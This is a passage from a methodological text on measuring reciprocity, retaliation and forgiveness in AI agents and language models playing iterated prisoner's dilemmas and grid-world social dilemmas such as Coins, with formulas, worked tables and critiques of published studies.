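The experimenter should calculate these figures separately for each partner before pooling them, because they fully describe an agent only if it responds to the previous round alone. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, defects after two defections in a row. Against always-defect, it cooperates after the first CD and defects after the second, so p(C|CD) is 0.5. Against a partner that defects at random in 10% of rounds, most defections are isolated, so p(C|CD) rises to about 0.91. If an agent responds to the same situation in clearly different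 ways with different partners, it is using more information than the last round contains.

### Reciprocity, persistence and matching

Four probabilities are hard to compare at a glance. Han and colleagues, who used them in an experiment on the scale of payoffs, split them into an overall level and three contrasts. Reciprocity is the effect of the partner's last move, persistence is the effect of the agent's own last move, and matching is the effect of the two moves having been the same. In symbols:

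reciprocity = ½ [p(C|CC) + p(C|DC) − p(C|CD) − p(C|DD)]

persistence = ½ [p(C|CC) + p(C|CD) − p(C|DC) − p(C|DD)]

matching = ½ [p(C|CC) + p(C|DD) − p(C|CD) − p(C|DC)]

The factor of ½ makes each contrast a difference between two averages, so it runs from −1 to 1. For example, an agent might have response probabilities of 0.98, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, in the usual order. Its average probability of cooperating is 0.79 after its partner cooperates and 0.20 after its partner defects, so its reciprocity is 0.59. Its persistence is 0.64 − 0.35 = 0.29, and its matching is 0.54 − 0.45 = 0.09. The table compares this agent with some fixed rules.

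| Agent | Average of the four | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repeats its own last move | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The example | 0.495 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

Win-stay lose-shift scores zero on reciprocity, although it is conditional. It cooperates only if it and its partner made the same move in the previous round. Its partner's cooperation therefore leads it to cooperate if it has just cooperated, but to defect if it has just defected. These opposite effects cancel out in the average. An experimenter who measured only reciprocity would put win-stay lose-shift in the same category as always-cooperate.

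Adding and subtracting the reciprocity and matching contrasts avoids this mistake. Their sum equals p(C|CC) − p(C|CD), the effect of the partner's last move when the agent has just cooperated. Reciprocity minus matching equals p(C|DC) − p(C|DD), the same effect when the agent has just defected. In the example, the two effects are 0.68 and 0.50. The agent ignores its partner's last move only if both effects are zero, which requires reciprocity and matching to both be zero.

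Persistence can be part of a conditional rule, even when it looks like inertia. If grim trigger has a one-round memory, its only record of a partner's older defection is its own continuing defection. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso hand-built a grim pricing rule that works the same way, with the agent's own last price indicating that punishment is under way. People show persistence too. Jung and Hoey (2017), in *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma*, summarise experiments in which each person played with several neighbours at once. The most common type of player cooperated more when more neighbours had cooperated, and also when they themselves had cooperated in the previous round.

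Some researchers compare only p(C|CD) and p(C|DC), the two situations in which the players made different moves. Han and colleagues warn that this shortcut confuses persistence with reciprocity. The difference p(C|CD) − p(C|DC) always equals persistence minus reciprocity. Consider an agent that cooperates with probabilities 0.95, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.05 after CC, CD, DC and DD. Its persistence is 0.60 and its reciprocity is 0.30. The agent does reciprocate, but it looks as if it does the opposite when only CD and DC are compared, because its stronger tendency to repeat its own last move makes it cooperate more often after being exploited (0.60) than after exploiting its partner (0.30).

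### How many games it takes

An estimated probability p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of times the agent met the situation. The standard error is largest at p = 0.5, where 100 observations give a standard error of 0.05. The number of games needed for 100 observations depends on the partner.

A tit-for-tat agent playing against always-defect is in situation CD only once per game, after the first round. It defects in the second round, and every later round follows DD. A hundred games of ten rounds each therefore produce 100 observations of CD, 800 of DD, and none of CC or DC. If the agent defects after all 100 instances of CD, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which overstates the certainty. An agent that cooperated 3% of the time after CD would still defect all 100 times in about one of every 20 such tests.

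With a partner that defects at random half the time, a tit-for-tat agent needs only half as many games. Fifty games give about 125 observations each of CC and CD, and 100 each of DC and DD, which is enough to estimate all four probabilities. Grim trigger still needs around 100 games because it stops cooperating after the partner's first defection, so it reaches CC and CD only about once each per game. An always-cooperate agent never reaches DC or DD, so the experimenter cannot calculate the contrasts without forcing a defection.

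Experimenters have to decide how to handle situations that rarely occur. Han and colleagues dropped any combination of model, language and payoff scale in which they had observed a situation fewer than 30 times, which left 212 of their 250 combinations. Even 30 observations can leave a standard error of 0.09. Such a cut-off also tends to remove agents that nearly always make the same move, because they rarely or never encounter some situations. Han and colleagues also tried cut-offs from 10 to 50 and a smoothed estimate that used every observation, and persistence still exceeded reciprocity on average in every model.

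Errors in the four probabilities carry over to the contrasts. If the errors are independent and each probability has a standard error of 0.05, each contrast also has a standard error of 0.05. But rounds from the same game may not be independent, particularly if the agent remembers more than one round. Han and colleagues allowed for this with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole games at random from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the contrasts each time. The spread of the recalculated contrasts measures their uncertainty. If the claim is about a training method rather than a single agent, the experimenter should draw whole training runs instead.

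None of this applies when an agent that always takes its most likely move plays a partner that follows a fixed rule. Every game from the same start will be identical, so only new partners, starting states or training runs add information.

Running enough games doesn't have to cost much, even with commercial language models. Han and colleagues had two copies of each model play 2,000 ten-round games, for a total of 40,000 decisions. This cost about $4 to $67 per model at list prices.

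### Estimating the mix of strategies

The response probabilities describe an agent's behavior but don't identify its strategy. Economists who study people in repeated games have long had the same problem, since they often want to know how common each strategy is but can see only the players' moves. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, introduced what researchers now call the Strategy Frequency Estimation Method. The researcher lists candidate strategies, assumes that each player follows one of them with occasional mistakes, and finds the mix of strategies that makes the observed moves most likely.

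In the version that Anwar and Georgalos use, a player makes the move its strategy prescribes with probability 1 − γ and the opposite move with probability γ. If a record of T rounds departs from strategy k in d of them, its likelihood under that strategy is

P(record | k) = (1 − γ)^(T − d) γ^d

The strategy's prescription in each round depends on what actually happened earlier, including any mistakes. With γ = 0.05, each additional departure makes a record 19 times less likely. A record that departs from tit-for-tat once and from grim trigger three times is therefore 361 times as likely under tit-for-tat. The method then chooses γ and the strategies' shares of the population, π_k, to maximise

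Σ_i ln [Σ_k π_k P(record i | k)]

where i runs over the players and the shares add up to 1. As *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (2023) notes, the shares and the error rate both describe the population. For trained agents, the natural population is a set of training runs, and π_k is then the share of runs that produced strategy k.

The method cannot distinguish between strategies that fit the records equally well. If every record shows unbroken mutual cooperation, always-cooperate and the three reciprocators have the same likelihood, and the formula depends only on the sum of their shares. Giving all the weight to tit-for-tat then fits exactly as well as giving it all to always-cooperate, but the software will still report a share for each strategy. Anwar and Georgalos estimated that 40% of people who could chat with GPT-5.2 before every round cooperated unconditionally,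 but they caution that too few games left mutual cooperation for the estimate to cleanly separate unconditional from conditional cooperators.

Anwar and Georgalos's estimates for GPT-5.2 show how much an agent's measured strategy can depend on its partner. In games with a single chat before the first round, they classed the model's play as 47.3% tit-for-tat and 42.9% grim trigger. In the other two conditions, tit-for-tat's share was 90.3% and 64.2%. They attribute the differences to the histories that the human players created, not to a change in the model. Scripted partners avoid much of this problem because they follow the same rules with every agent tested.

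The results also depend on the list of candidate strategies. Anwar and Georgalos used six, down from 24 in an earlier study of the same game, because a long list can overfit short games. But a short list may omit the agent's actual strategy, and the method then counts departures from the closest candidate as errors. Suppose an agent plays tit-for-two-tats, which is not on the list. Against always-defect, it departs from tit-for-tat only in the second round, so the method would report tit-for-tat (or grim trigger, which fits equally well) with an error rate of 10%. A researcher can catch this by checking where the departures fall, because these occur in the same round of every game and real mistakes would not.

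Lists of strategies drawn from research on people may not suit trained agents. Anwar and Georgalos cite work by Kasberger and colleagues in which Q-learning agents sustained cooperation partly through a cycling strategy that people hardly ever use. An agent following this strategy changes its move after a good payoff as well as a bad one.

The error term is another weak point. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) points out that it assumes the same rate of mistakes whatever the payoffs, whereas some alternative models make mistakes rarer when more is at stake. Trained agents' error rates also differ between familiar and unfamiliar situations. Suppose 90 of 100 recorded rounds follow mutual cooperation, and an agent that otherwise resembles tit-for-tat makes no mistakes in those rounds but makes four in the other ten. The method would estimate an error rate of 4%, although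 the agent departs from tit-for-tat 40% of the time in the situations the test is about.

Researchers do not always mean the same thing by the method's name. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, used the name for a version that gives a language model's record a score between 0 and 1 for each strategy, and these scores need not add up to 1. A cooperative record can therefore score highly for several strategies at once. The usual version divides a fixed total among the strategies, so the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable.

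### Matching a record to the nearest rule

A simpler approach is to check which textbook rules would have produced exactly the moves seen in each game. Han and colleagues did this with always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. Their program returned every rule that fitted, so a game of unbroken mutual cooperation matched every rule except always-defect. They kept games that fitted several rules separate from those that fitted exactly one and those that fitted none, which were the majority.

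Han and colleagues also wanted a single label for each game. When exact matching could not supply one, they used a small neural network trained on artificial games. It chose among the rules that fitted the game or, if none did, picked the rule the game most resembled. Some labels were much better supported than others. About 36% of the always-defect labels and 24% of the always-cooperate labels came from games that fitted only that rule, but 95% of the tit-for-tat labels and 97% of the win-stay lose-shift labels went to games that fitted no rule. Han and colleagues therefore treat the labels only as resemblances. The network's accuracy also fell from 98.5% on games like those it had trained on to 81% when a fifth of the moves were errors. Two of the language models departed from their nearest rule at a similar rate, in roughly two rounds out of ten.

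Two departures in ten rounds are weaker evidence of a match than they may seem. An agent that tosses a fair coin every round will differ from the nearer of always-cooperate and always-defect in only 3.8 rounds on average, and adding more rules to the list can only lower that average.

Even if an agent's moves fit one rule perfectly and no other rule on the list, the agent may be following a rule that isn't listed. Han and colleagues' list of four rules, for example, doesn't include grim trigger. Against always-defect, an agent playing grim trigger makes the same moves as tit-for-tat, and those moves fit none of the other three rules. A game against suspicious tit-for-tat would reveal the mistake, because the agent's moves would then fit none of the four.

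## Testing the response to being exploited

An always-defect partner shows whether an agent stops cooperating, but gives it no reason to start again. To test whether the agent will resume cooperation, the experimenter needs a partner that defects at chosen moments and otherwise cooperates. The experimenter can then test separately whether the agent notices a defection, whether it retaliates, for how long, and whether it cooperates again when its partner does.

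### A script with two defections

Suppose the partner defects in rounds 5 and 9 of a twelve-round game and cooperates in every other round, whatever the agent does. The standard strategies would play as follows:

| Round | 1–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's script | C | D | C | C | C | D | C | C | C |
| Always-cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
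| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | C | C | D | C | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | C | D | D | D | D | C | C | C |

Always-cooperate cooperates in every round. Tit-for-tat defects only in rounds 6 and 10, and grim trigger defects from round 6 on. Win-stay lose-shift gets 0 points when the partner defects in round 5, so it switches to defecting. It then gets 5 points a round while the partner cooperates, so it keeps defecting. The partner defects again in round 9, which cuts win-stay lose-shift's payoff to 1, so it goes back to cooperating in round 10.

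If the partner had defected only in round 5, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift would have produced identical records, because both would have defected from round 6 to the end. The length of win-stay lose-shift's defection does not measure how severely it punishes, because the experimenter sets that length by choosing when the partner defects again. If the second defection had come in round 12 instead of round 9, the agent would have defected for seven rounds instead of four.

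The total score is a poor measure here. With Axelrod's payoffs, grim trigger earns 43 points, win-stay lose-shift 37, tit-for-tat 34 and always-cooperate 30. This partner never punishes defection, so the least forgiving strategy scores highest.

Alternatively, the tester can have two copies of the agent play each other and force one copy to defect once. This separates all four strategies. Two always-cooperate players keep cooperating, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other, and two grim-trigger players end up defecting forever. Two win-stay lose-shift players both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. But because each copy reacts to the other, it can be hard to tell which copy's response kept a conflict going if the policy is unknown and partly random. A scripted partner avoids this problem.

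### Controls

An agent that defects in rounds 6 and 10 of every game, whatever its partner does, would play exactly like tit-for-tat on this script. A control run in which the partner never defects distinguishes the two, because tit-for-tat then cooperates throughout while the other agent still defects in rounds 6 and 10. The experimenter can also move the partner's defections to rounds 3 and 7, which should move tit-for-tat's retaliation to rounds 4 and 8. This change can also reveal an agent that retaliates early in a game but not late, or the reverse.

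The control run matters even more for agents that choose their moves partly at random. Suppose an agent defects in round 6 in 60 of 100 games with the forced defection and in 20 of 100 games without it. The forced defection raised the rate by 40 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6, so reporting a retaliation rate of 60% would overstate the effect. In a simulation, the experimenter can save the game after round 4 and continue it with and without the forced defection, so that both versions share the same history.

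If the experimenter can read the agent's move probabilities, the same comparison can show whether the defection affected the agent at all. If the probability of cooperating falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the defection clearly had an effect, even though the agent will not retaliate in most games.

Isolated defections can miss an agent that retaliates only after several of them. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, designed a reinforcement-learning agent that learns one cooperative and one defecting policy. It uses a running total to switch between them:

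G_t = max{0, G_(t−1) + δ_t}

Here δ_t is the adjustment for round t. The total can't fall below zero, so a partner can't build up unlimited credit by cooperating for a long time. Suppose, for illustration, that each defection adds 1, each cooperative move subtracts 0.5, and the agent starts defecting when the total reaches 3. On the two-defection script the total never rises above 1, so the agent looks like always-cooperate. If the partner defects in every round from round 5, the total reaches 3 in round 7 and the agent defects in round 8.

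A long run of defections also shows whether an agent's return to cooperation depends on its partner. An agent that punishes for one round and then cooperates regardless plays exactly like tit-for-tat on the original script. If the partner instead defects in rounds 5 to 8, tit-for-tat defects in rounds 6 to 9, but this agent cooperates again in round 7.

### Two meanings of forgiveness

Researchers use the word "forgiveness" for two different measurements. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, uses it for the probability of cooperating immediately after the partner defects, as does *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026). Ong and colleagues use it for the probability of cooperating after the partner has defected and then cooperated again. On the two-defection script, Affonso's measure looks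 at the agent's moves in rounds 6 and 10, and Ong and colleagues' measure looks at rounds 7 and 11:

| Agent | Cooperates right after a defection | Cooperates after the partner's return |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Grim trigger | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Tit-for-tat is completely unforgiving if forgiveness means cooperating right after the partner defects, and completely forgiving if it means cooperating once the partner cooperates again. The first measure equals 1 minus the rate of immediate retaliation, so reporting it alongside that rate adds nothing. The experimenter has to see how the agent responds after the partner returns to cooperation to tell tit-for-tat from grim trigger.

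Definitions of retaliation differ too. *Nicer Than Humans* counts only responses to unprovoked defections, so it excludes responses to a partner's own retaliation. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies* has two measures of reciprocity. The one it calls "reciprocity" is the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperates, which is 1 for an agent that always cooperates. Its "degree of reciprocity" subtracts the probability of cooperating after the partner defects, so it is 0 for the same agent.

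These distinctions affect how to read Affonso's results, which include frontier models from early 2026. He tested 25 language models on 38 games, ten of which he classed as cooperation games. The prompts stated how many rounds there would be. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated after each kind of move by the partner, with Affonso's labels:

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Label |
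|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocal |

Affonso compares the Gemini models to grim trigger because they cooperated less than 3% of the time after a defection. But tit-for-tat would cooperate 0% of the time in that case. GPT-4.1 also cooperated less often after a defection than Gemini 3 Pro, but was still labelled a "strict reciprocator".

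The rate after cooperation is somewhat better evidence, since an agent playing grim trigger would keep defecting after its partner resumed cooperating. All three Gemini models scored below Claude Opus 4.6 on this measure. Part of the gap comes from the end of the game. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro never cooperated in round 10, while Opus 4.6 did so 57% of the time. An agent that reciprocated perfectly until it defected in round 10 would score 89% with a partner that always cooperates. The figures also pool all the cooperation games and all the partners, and the frontier models played each combination of game and partner only once. A timed script is needed to test whether the Gemini models refuse to resume cooperation.

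Affonso writes that Llama's pattern matches no known heuristic, but a win-stay lose-shift player that opens with defection would produce a stronger version of the same pattern. Against always-cooperate, defecting keeps earning a high payoff, so the player never cooperates. Against always-defect, it cooperates about half the time. If its results were pooled over those two partners, it would appear to reward defection and punish cooperation. Llama may not be following that rule, but the averages don't exclude it.

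### Why an agent might keep defecting

An agent that keeps defecting after its partner starts cooperating again may be punishing the partner. It may also have found that the partner is safe to exploit, or have misjudged what kind of partner it is playing.

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had language models play ten-round games with a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the preprint appeared in 2023, never cooperated again after the defection, and Akata and colleagues called it unforgiving. The result largely held when they changed the names and order of the options, the cover story, the length of the game and the units of the payoffs. In the tests that varied names, order and units, both players cooperated in the same round at most 10% of the time, except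 in two versions that paid in coins.

The payoffs were 8 each for mutual cooperation, 5 each for mutual defection, and 10 and 0 when only one player defected. Against this partner, an agent that cooperates in round 1 and then always defects scores 90, while one that retaliates once and resumes cooperation in round 3 scores 74. An opportunist would therefore keep defecting, like grim trigger, and so would win-stay lose-shift. A single early defection by the partner cannot distinguish either of them from grim trigger.

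In one variation, the experimenters told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, and it defected in every round. This looks like exploitation, because a defection in round 1 cannot be retaliation for an earlier move. But when they told GPT-4 in another variation that its partner could make mistakes, it started cooperating again. Exploiting the partner would have been just as profitable here, so GPT-4 was not simply maximising its score.

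A better test would have the partner play tit-for-tat after its forced defection, in a game with no announced end. If the agent defected, the partner would then defect in the next round, so a patient opportunist would cooperate. Grim trigger would still defect, and win-stay lose-shift would repeat its three-round cycle of two defections and one cooperative move.

*GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) reports that GPT-4 rarely returned to cooperation after a round in which both players had defected, whether the prompt made it selfish or concerned with fairness. This is weak evidence about forgiveness in Ong and colleagues' sense, because the partner had not returned to cooperation either, and tit-for-tat would also have kept defecting.

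Misjudging the partner is harder to detect from moves alone. Das, Dube and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, therefore measured a model's beliefs about its partner separately from its choices. They used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning before it moves. After each sentence of that reasoning, they asked the model two multiple-choice questions, what kind of partner it was facing and what it would play. They took the answers from the probabilities the model gave to each option.

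The model played 50 games of 30 rounds with each of five partners and could see only the last ten rounds. Against tit-for-tat, it increasingly mistook its partner for always-defect as mutual defections accumulated, and it became more likely to defect. In 94.6% of the rounds where its final answer misidentified tit-for-tat, it had identified it correctly earlier in its reasoning. The mistake is partly excusable, since ten rounds of mutual defection fit both kinds of partner and the model would have had to cooperate to tell them apart.

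A correct response doesn't show that the model has identified its partner, either. Against a partner that moved at random, the model identified the partner's type correctly only 26% of the time, but it chose the best move with an average probability of 87%. The best move was to defect, which the model tended to do when unsure.

### Compliance and short horizons

Jung and colleagues' SODE experiments measure the response to exploitation over whole 30-round games, in two ways. One measure, Δ_reg, is the agent's cooperation rate with generous partners minus its rate with extortionate ones. The other is the drop in cooperation after the agent has been exploited, compared with after mutual cooperation:

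ρ_drop = p(C|CC) − p(C|CD)

The drop in the agent's cooperation rate, from rounds after mutual cooperation to rounds after it cooperated and its partner defected, is 1 for tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift, and 0 for always-cooperate. The agent cooperated in the previous round in both cases, so a tendency to repeat its own last move cannot affect the result.

All five models were small and open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and two were ordinary instruction-tuned models, trained to follow requests. Jung and colleagues also tested one model of each type with an added reminder that the best choice for a single round may not give the highest total over the game.

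| Model | Type | Δ_reg | ρ_drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| gemma-3-12b-it | Instruction-tuned | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B with reminder | Reasoning | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with reminder | Instruction-tuned | −0.10 | −0.18 |

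Jung and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models tend to comply passively with exploitation, while reasoning models focus too much on the immediate payoff. Qwen and Llama fit this description well. Olmo doesn't, because it is a reasoning model that reduced its cooperation after a defection even less than Gemma did. With five models, it is hard to say how much of the contrast comes from the type of training.

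Qwen's written reasoning in one game had a short horizon. It assumed that the partner would cooperate with some fixed probability p, so cooperating would earn 3p on average and defecting would earn 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, which is always more. That is correct for a single round, but it ignores how a defection affects the partner's later moves. This short horizon may also explain why Qwen's Δ_reg was only 0.53 when its ρ_drop was 0.93. Qwen nearly always retaliated, but it also defected against generous partners without provocation.

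The reminder raised Qwen's Δ_reg to 0.80 and left its ρ_drop almost unchanged. Qwen's retaliation was already close to its maximum, and the improvement came from continuing to cooperate with generous partners. Against the extortioners, Qwen's cooperation still collapsed quickly, although steady cooperation would have earned it more than mutual defection. So the reminder made Qwen behave more like a reciprocator than a patient opportunist. It changed Llama's behavior very little.

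One of SODE's summary tables makes the effect look larger than it was by comparing the average baseline for all three reasoning models (0.29) with the figure for Qwen alone (0.80). Qwen's own baseline was 0.53.

These games are less useful for testing whether an agent resumes cooperation when its partner does. The extortioners defect in the first round and never cooperate in the round after the agent defects. Once the agent has stopped cooperating, it has to resume first, so an agent that would readily follow its partner back to cooperation never gets the chance.

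### Why an agent might not retaliate

Failure to retaliate is just as ambiguous. *Nicer Than Humans* tested three models from 2023 and 2024 in 100-round games with partners that cooperated at random, at rates from 0 to 100%. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving and slow to retaliate when their partner defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 mostly defected unless its partner always cooperated. Testing only with a partner that always defects would not have revealed this difference in tolerance.

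A model's cooperation can fall gradually as its partners become more hostile even if the model is not estimating how hostile they are. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, would defect in about 1% of rounds with a partner that defects 10% of the time, 9% with one that defects 30% of the time, and 25% with one that defects half the time, because it defects only after two defections in a row, which become more common as the partner defects more often.

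If an agent does not retaliate at all, it may be cooperating indiscriminately. Testers can check this by having several different partners exploit it for a sustained period, starting at different points in the game. An agent that merely tolerates occasional defections should eventually stop cooperating.

The agent may instead not have been trained in this situation, so that its response is left over from its starting values, as in Bertrand and colleagues' example. The experimenter can count how often the situation came up in the training logs, then train new agents from different starting values. The new agents should mostly respond the same way if training shaped the response, but vary with their starting values if it didn't. An agent that cooperates after every defection because of its starting values is still an indiscriminate cooperator, but the finding applies only to that agent, not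 to the training method. Outsiders cannot run this check on a commercial language model because they lack its training logs and cannot retrain it.

The remaining possibility is that the agent isn't following the game. With a reinforcement-learning agent, the experimenter should confirm that the partner's last move is among its inputs and that changing this input changes the network's internal activity. With a language model, the experimenter can ask it questions about the game. *Nicer Than Humans* tested its models in every round on the rules, what had happened in particular earlier rounds, and the running totals. Most accuracy scores were between 0.8 and 1. With an earlier version of the prompt that left out the players' total points, Llama 2 did much worse on questions that required counting.

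Such questions are a fairer check of understanding than the agent's moves. *Nicer Than Humans* also used moves to decide how many past rounds to show the models. The experimenters tried different numbers on Llama 2 with an always-defect partner, assuming that a model that recognised the pattern would defect. But an indiscriminate cooperator could understand the game and still cooperate, so anyone using this criterion would mistake its disposition for confusion.

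Correct answers do not guarantee that a model will use what it knows. In a coordination game run by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 played a partner that alternated between two options. From round 5 it could predict the partner's next move correctly, yet it kept choosing its own preferred option. Wrong answers are more informative, because they give the experimenter a reason not to interpret the moves as a strategy. Llama-3.1-8B would be a good candidate for this check, since it cooperated more often after being exploited than after mutual cooperation.

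## Building probes for games played over space and time

In the games so far, one of the two moves is "cooperate", so an experimenter can script a partner in a line or two of code and count the agent's responses. In a grid world, an agent moves one square at a time, and a single step is neither cooperation nor defection. The experimenter therefore has to decide which sequences of actions count as cooperating, and then build partners that can perform them.

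### Defining cooperation

The two-player game Coins is a common example. Red and blue coins appear on a small board, and each player has a colour. A player earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. A definition based on behaviour would measure cooperation by how many of the other player's coins an agent leaves alone. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody keeps a river clean, the natural measure is the time an agent spends cleaning.

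Counts like these are easy to log but can mislead, because an agent that is too slow to reach any coin first also leaves its partner's coins alone. A safer measure is the share of its partner's coins that the agent left, counting only those it could have taken.

The alternative is to define cooperation by its effect on payoffs. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, count a pair of policies as cooperative if it maximises the two players' combined reward. A player who takes a partner's coin gains 1 point and the partner loses 2, so a pair does best if each player collects only its own colour. They applied the same definition to a version of the video game Pong in which the player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2. Every point scored lowers the total, so cooperators hit the ball gently back and forth.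 The definition suits symmetric games like these. In an asymmetric game, one player might have to give up most of its own reward to raise the total, and it would be odd to call refusing to do so defection.

The payoff definition also provides a way to build partners. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained pairs of agents under two reward schemes. Agents rewarded for the pair's combined score learned to collect only their own coins, and agents rewarded for their own score learned to grab every coin. These networks can serve as the always-cooperate and always-defect partners.

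A useful first step in testing for conditional cooperation is to check that the agent has some memory. In both of these games, the current picture of the board doesn't show what the partner did earlier. An agent that sees only that picture can't reward or punish its partner's past behaviour, however it was trained.

### Three scores from two partners

Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed three measures based on the trained cooperator, C, and the trained defector, D. S₁(X, Y) is the average reward of an agent X paired with a partner Y, and S₂(X, Y) is the partner's average reward.

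SelfMatch(X) = S₁(X, X)

Safety(X) = S₁(X, D) − S₁(D, D)

IncentC(X) = S₂(X, C) − S₂(X, D)

SelfMatch is the familiar self-play score. Safety is how much less reward the agent gets against a defector than it would by defecting too. IncentC is how much more reward a partner gets by cooperating with the agent than by defecting. Unlike most of the scores so far, it uses the partner's reward.

The ten-round prisoner's dilemma shows what the three measures can separate:

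| Agent under test | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 30 | −10 | −20 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | −1 | 16 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | −1 | 16 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 30 | −5 | 0 |
| Opportunist | 30 | 0 | −10 |
| Always-defect | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| First-round convention | 28 | −9 | −46 |

The opportunist's SelfMatch assumes that two opportunists deter each other from defecting. Its Safety is perfect, and only its IncentC shows that it is an opportunist, because a partner that always cooperates with it gets nothing. The convention also stands out, because a stranger does far better by defecting against its followers than by cooperating. But the measures don't distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger, because they use only the two unconditional partners.

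In Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich compared their two trained policies with two agents that switch between them. One is a version of tit-for-tat and the other a version of grim trigger:

| Agent under test | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cooperator | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Pure defector | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Tit-for-tat agent | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim agent | 2 | 0 | −59 |

A partner earned 65 points by cooperating with the tit-for-tat agent and 32 by defecting, which gives an IncentC of 33. The agent still loses 16 points to a defector. It punishes for a limited time and then returns to cooperation regardless of what the partner did in the meantime, so a persistent defector can exploit it again.

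The Pong results are less certain. The paper's summary gives the tit-for-tat agent a Safety of −1 and an IncentC of 2.5, but its full tournament results imply about −4 and 0.

### Same result, different route

The grim agent scores almost exactly the same as a pure defector, although two grim-trigger players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate forever. The difference arises because the agent compares each of its partner's moves with the move its own cooperative network would have made in the partner's place. It treats any mismatch as defection and then defects for the rest of the game.

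Two cooperators can easily take different routes to the same coin, so mismatches happen almost immediately. A pure cooperator earned −56 against the grim agent, the same as against a pure defector. Using this agent as a grim-trigger probe would in effect repeat the always-defect test.

The tit-for-tat agent avoids this problem by asking how much the partner gained from its move. If the partner departs from the expected move, the agent simulates two batches of games from that point. One batch starts with the partner's actual move and the other with the expected move, and both players cooperate from then on. The difference in the partner's average reward is its estimated gain, which Lerer and Peysakhovich call a debit:

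debit = Q(s, actual move) − Q(s, expected move)

Here, s is the current state of the game and Q is the partner's expected future reward. A detour that reaches the same coin at the same time has a debit of about zero, while taking the wrong coin has a positive debit. The agent adds up the debits, and when the total passes a threshold, it defects for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained.

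This method needs accurate estimates for situations that cooperative play never produces. Cooperators never take each other's coins, so a network trained only on cooperative play may give a poor estimate of the value of taking one. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore relied mainly on simulated games. They also trained a network to make the estimates, but it needed extra training in which one player mixed cooperative, selfish and random behaviour.

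Judging cooperation by payoffs allows for different ways of cooperating only if those ways are compatible. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that they are, so that swapping partners between two pairs that cooperate differently does not lower the total payoff. Many conventions break this assumption. If one agent expects to pass on the left and its new partner expects to pass on the right, both lose reward although neither is trying to exploit the other. Re-pairing agents from separate training runs tests for such a convention more directly.

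A learning agent can serve as a probe too. Lerer and Peysakhovich froze one agent and trained a new, selfish agent against it in Coins. The new agent learned to exploit a pure cooperator but to cooperate with the tit-for-tat agent. Such a learner might discover a weakness in the frozen agent that a scripted defector would miss, such as overlooking occasional small thefts. Failing to find a weakness is weaker evidence than finding one, because the learner may have learned badly. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried this in Pong, where their learning algorithm was unstable.

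### Partners the agent cannot see

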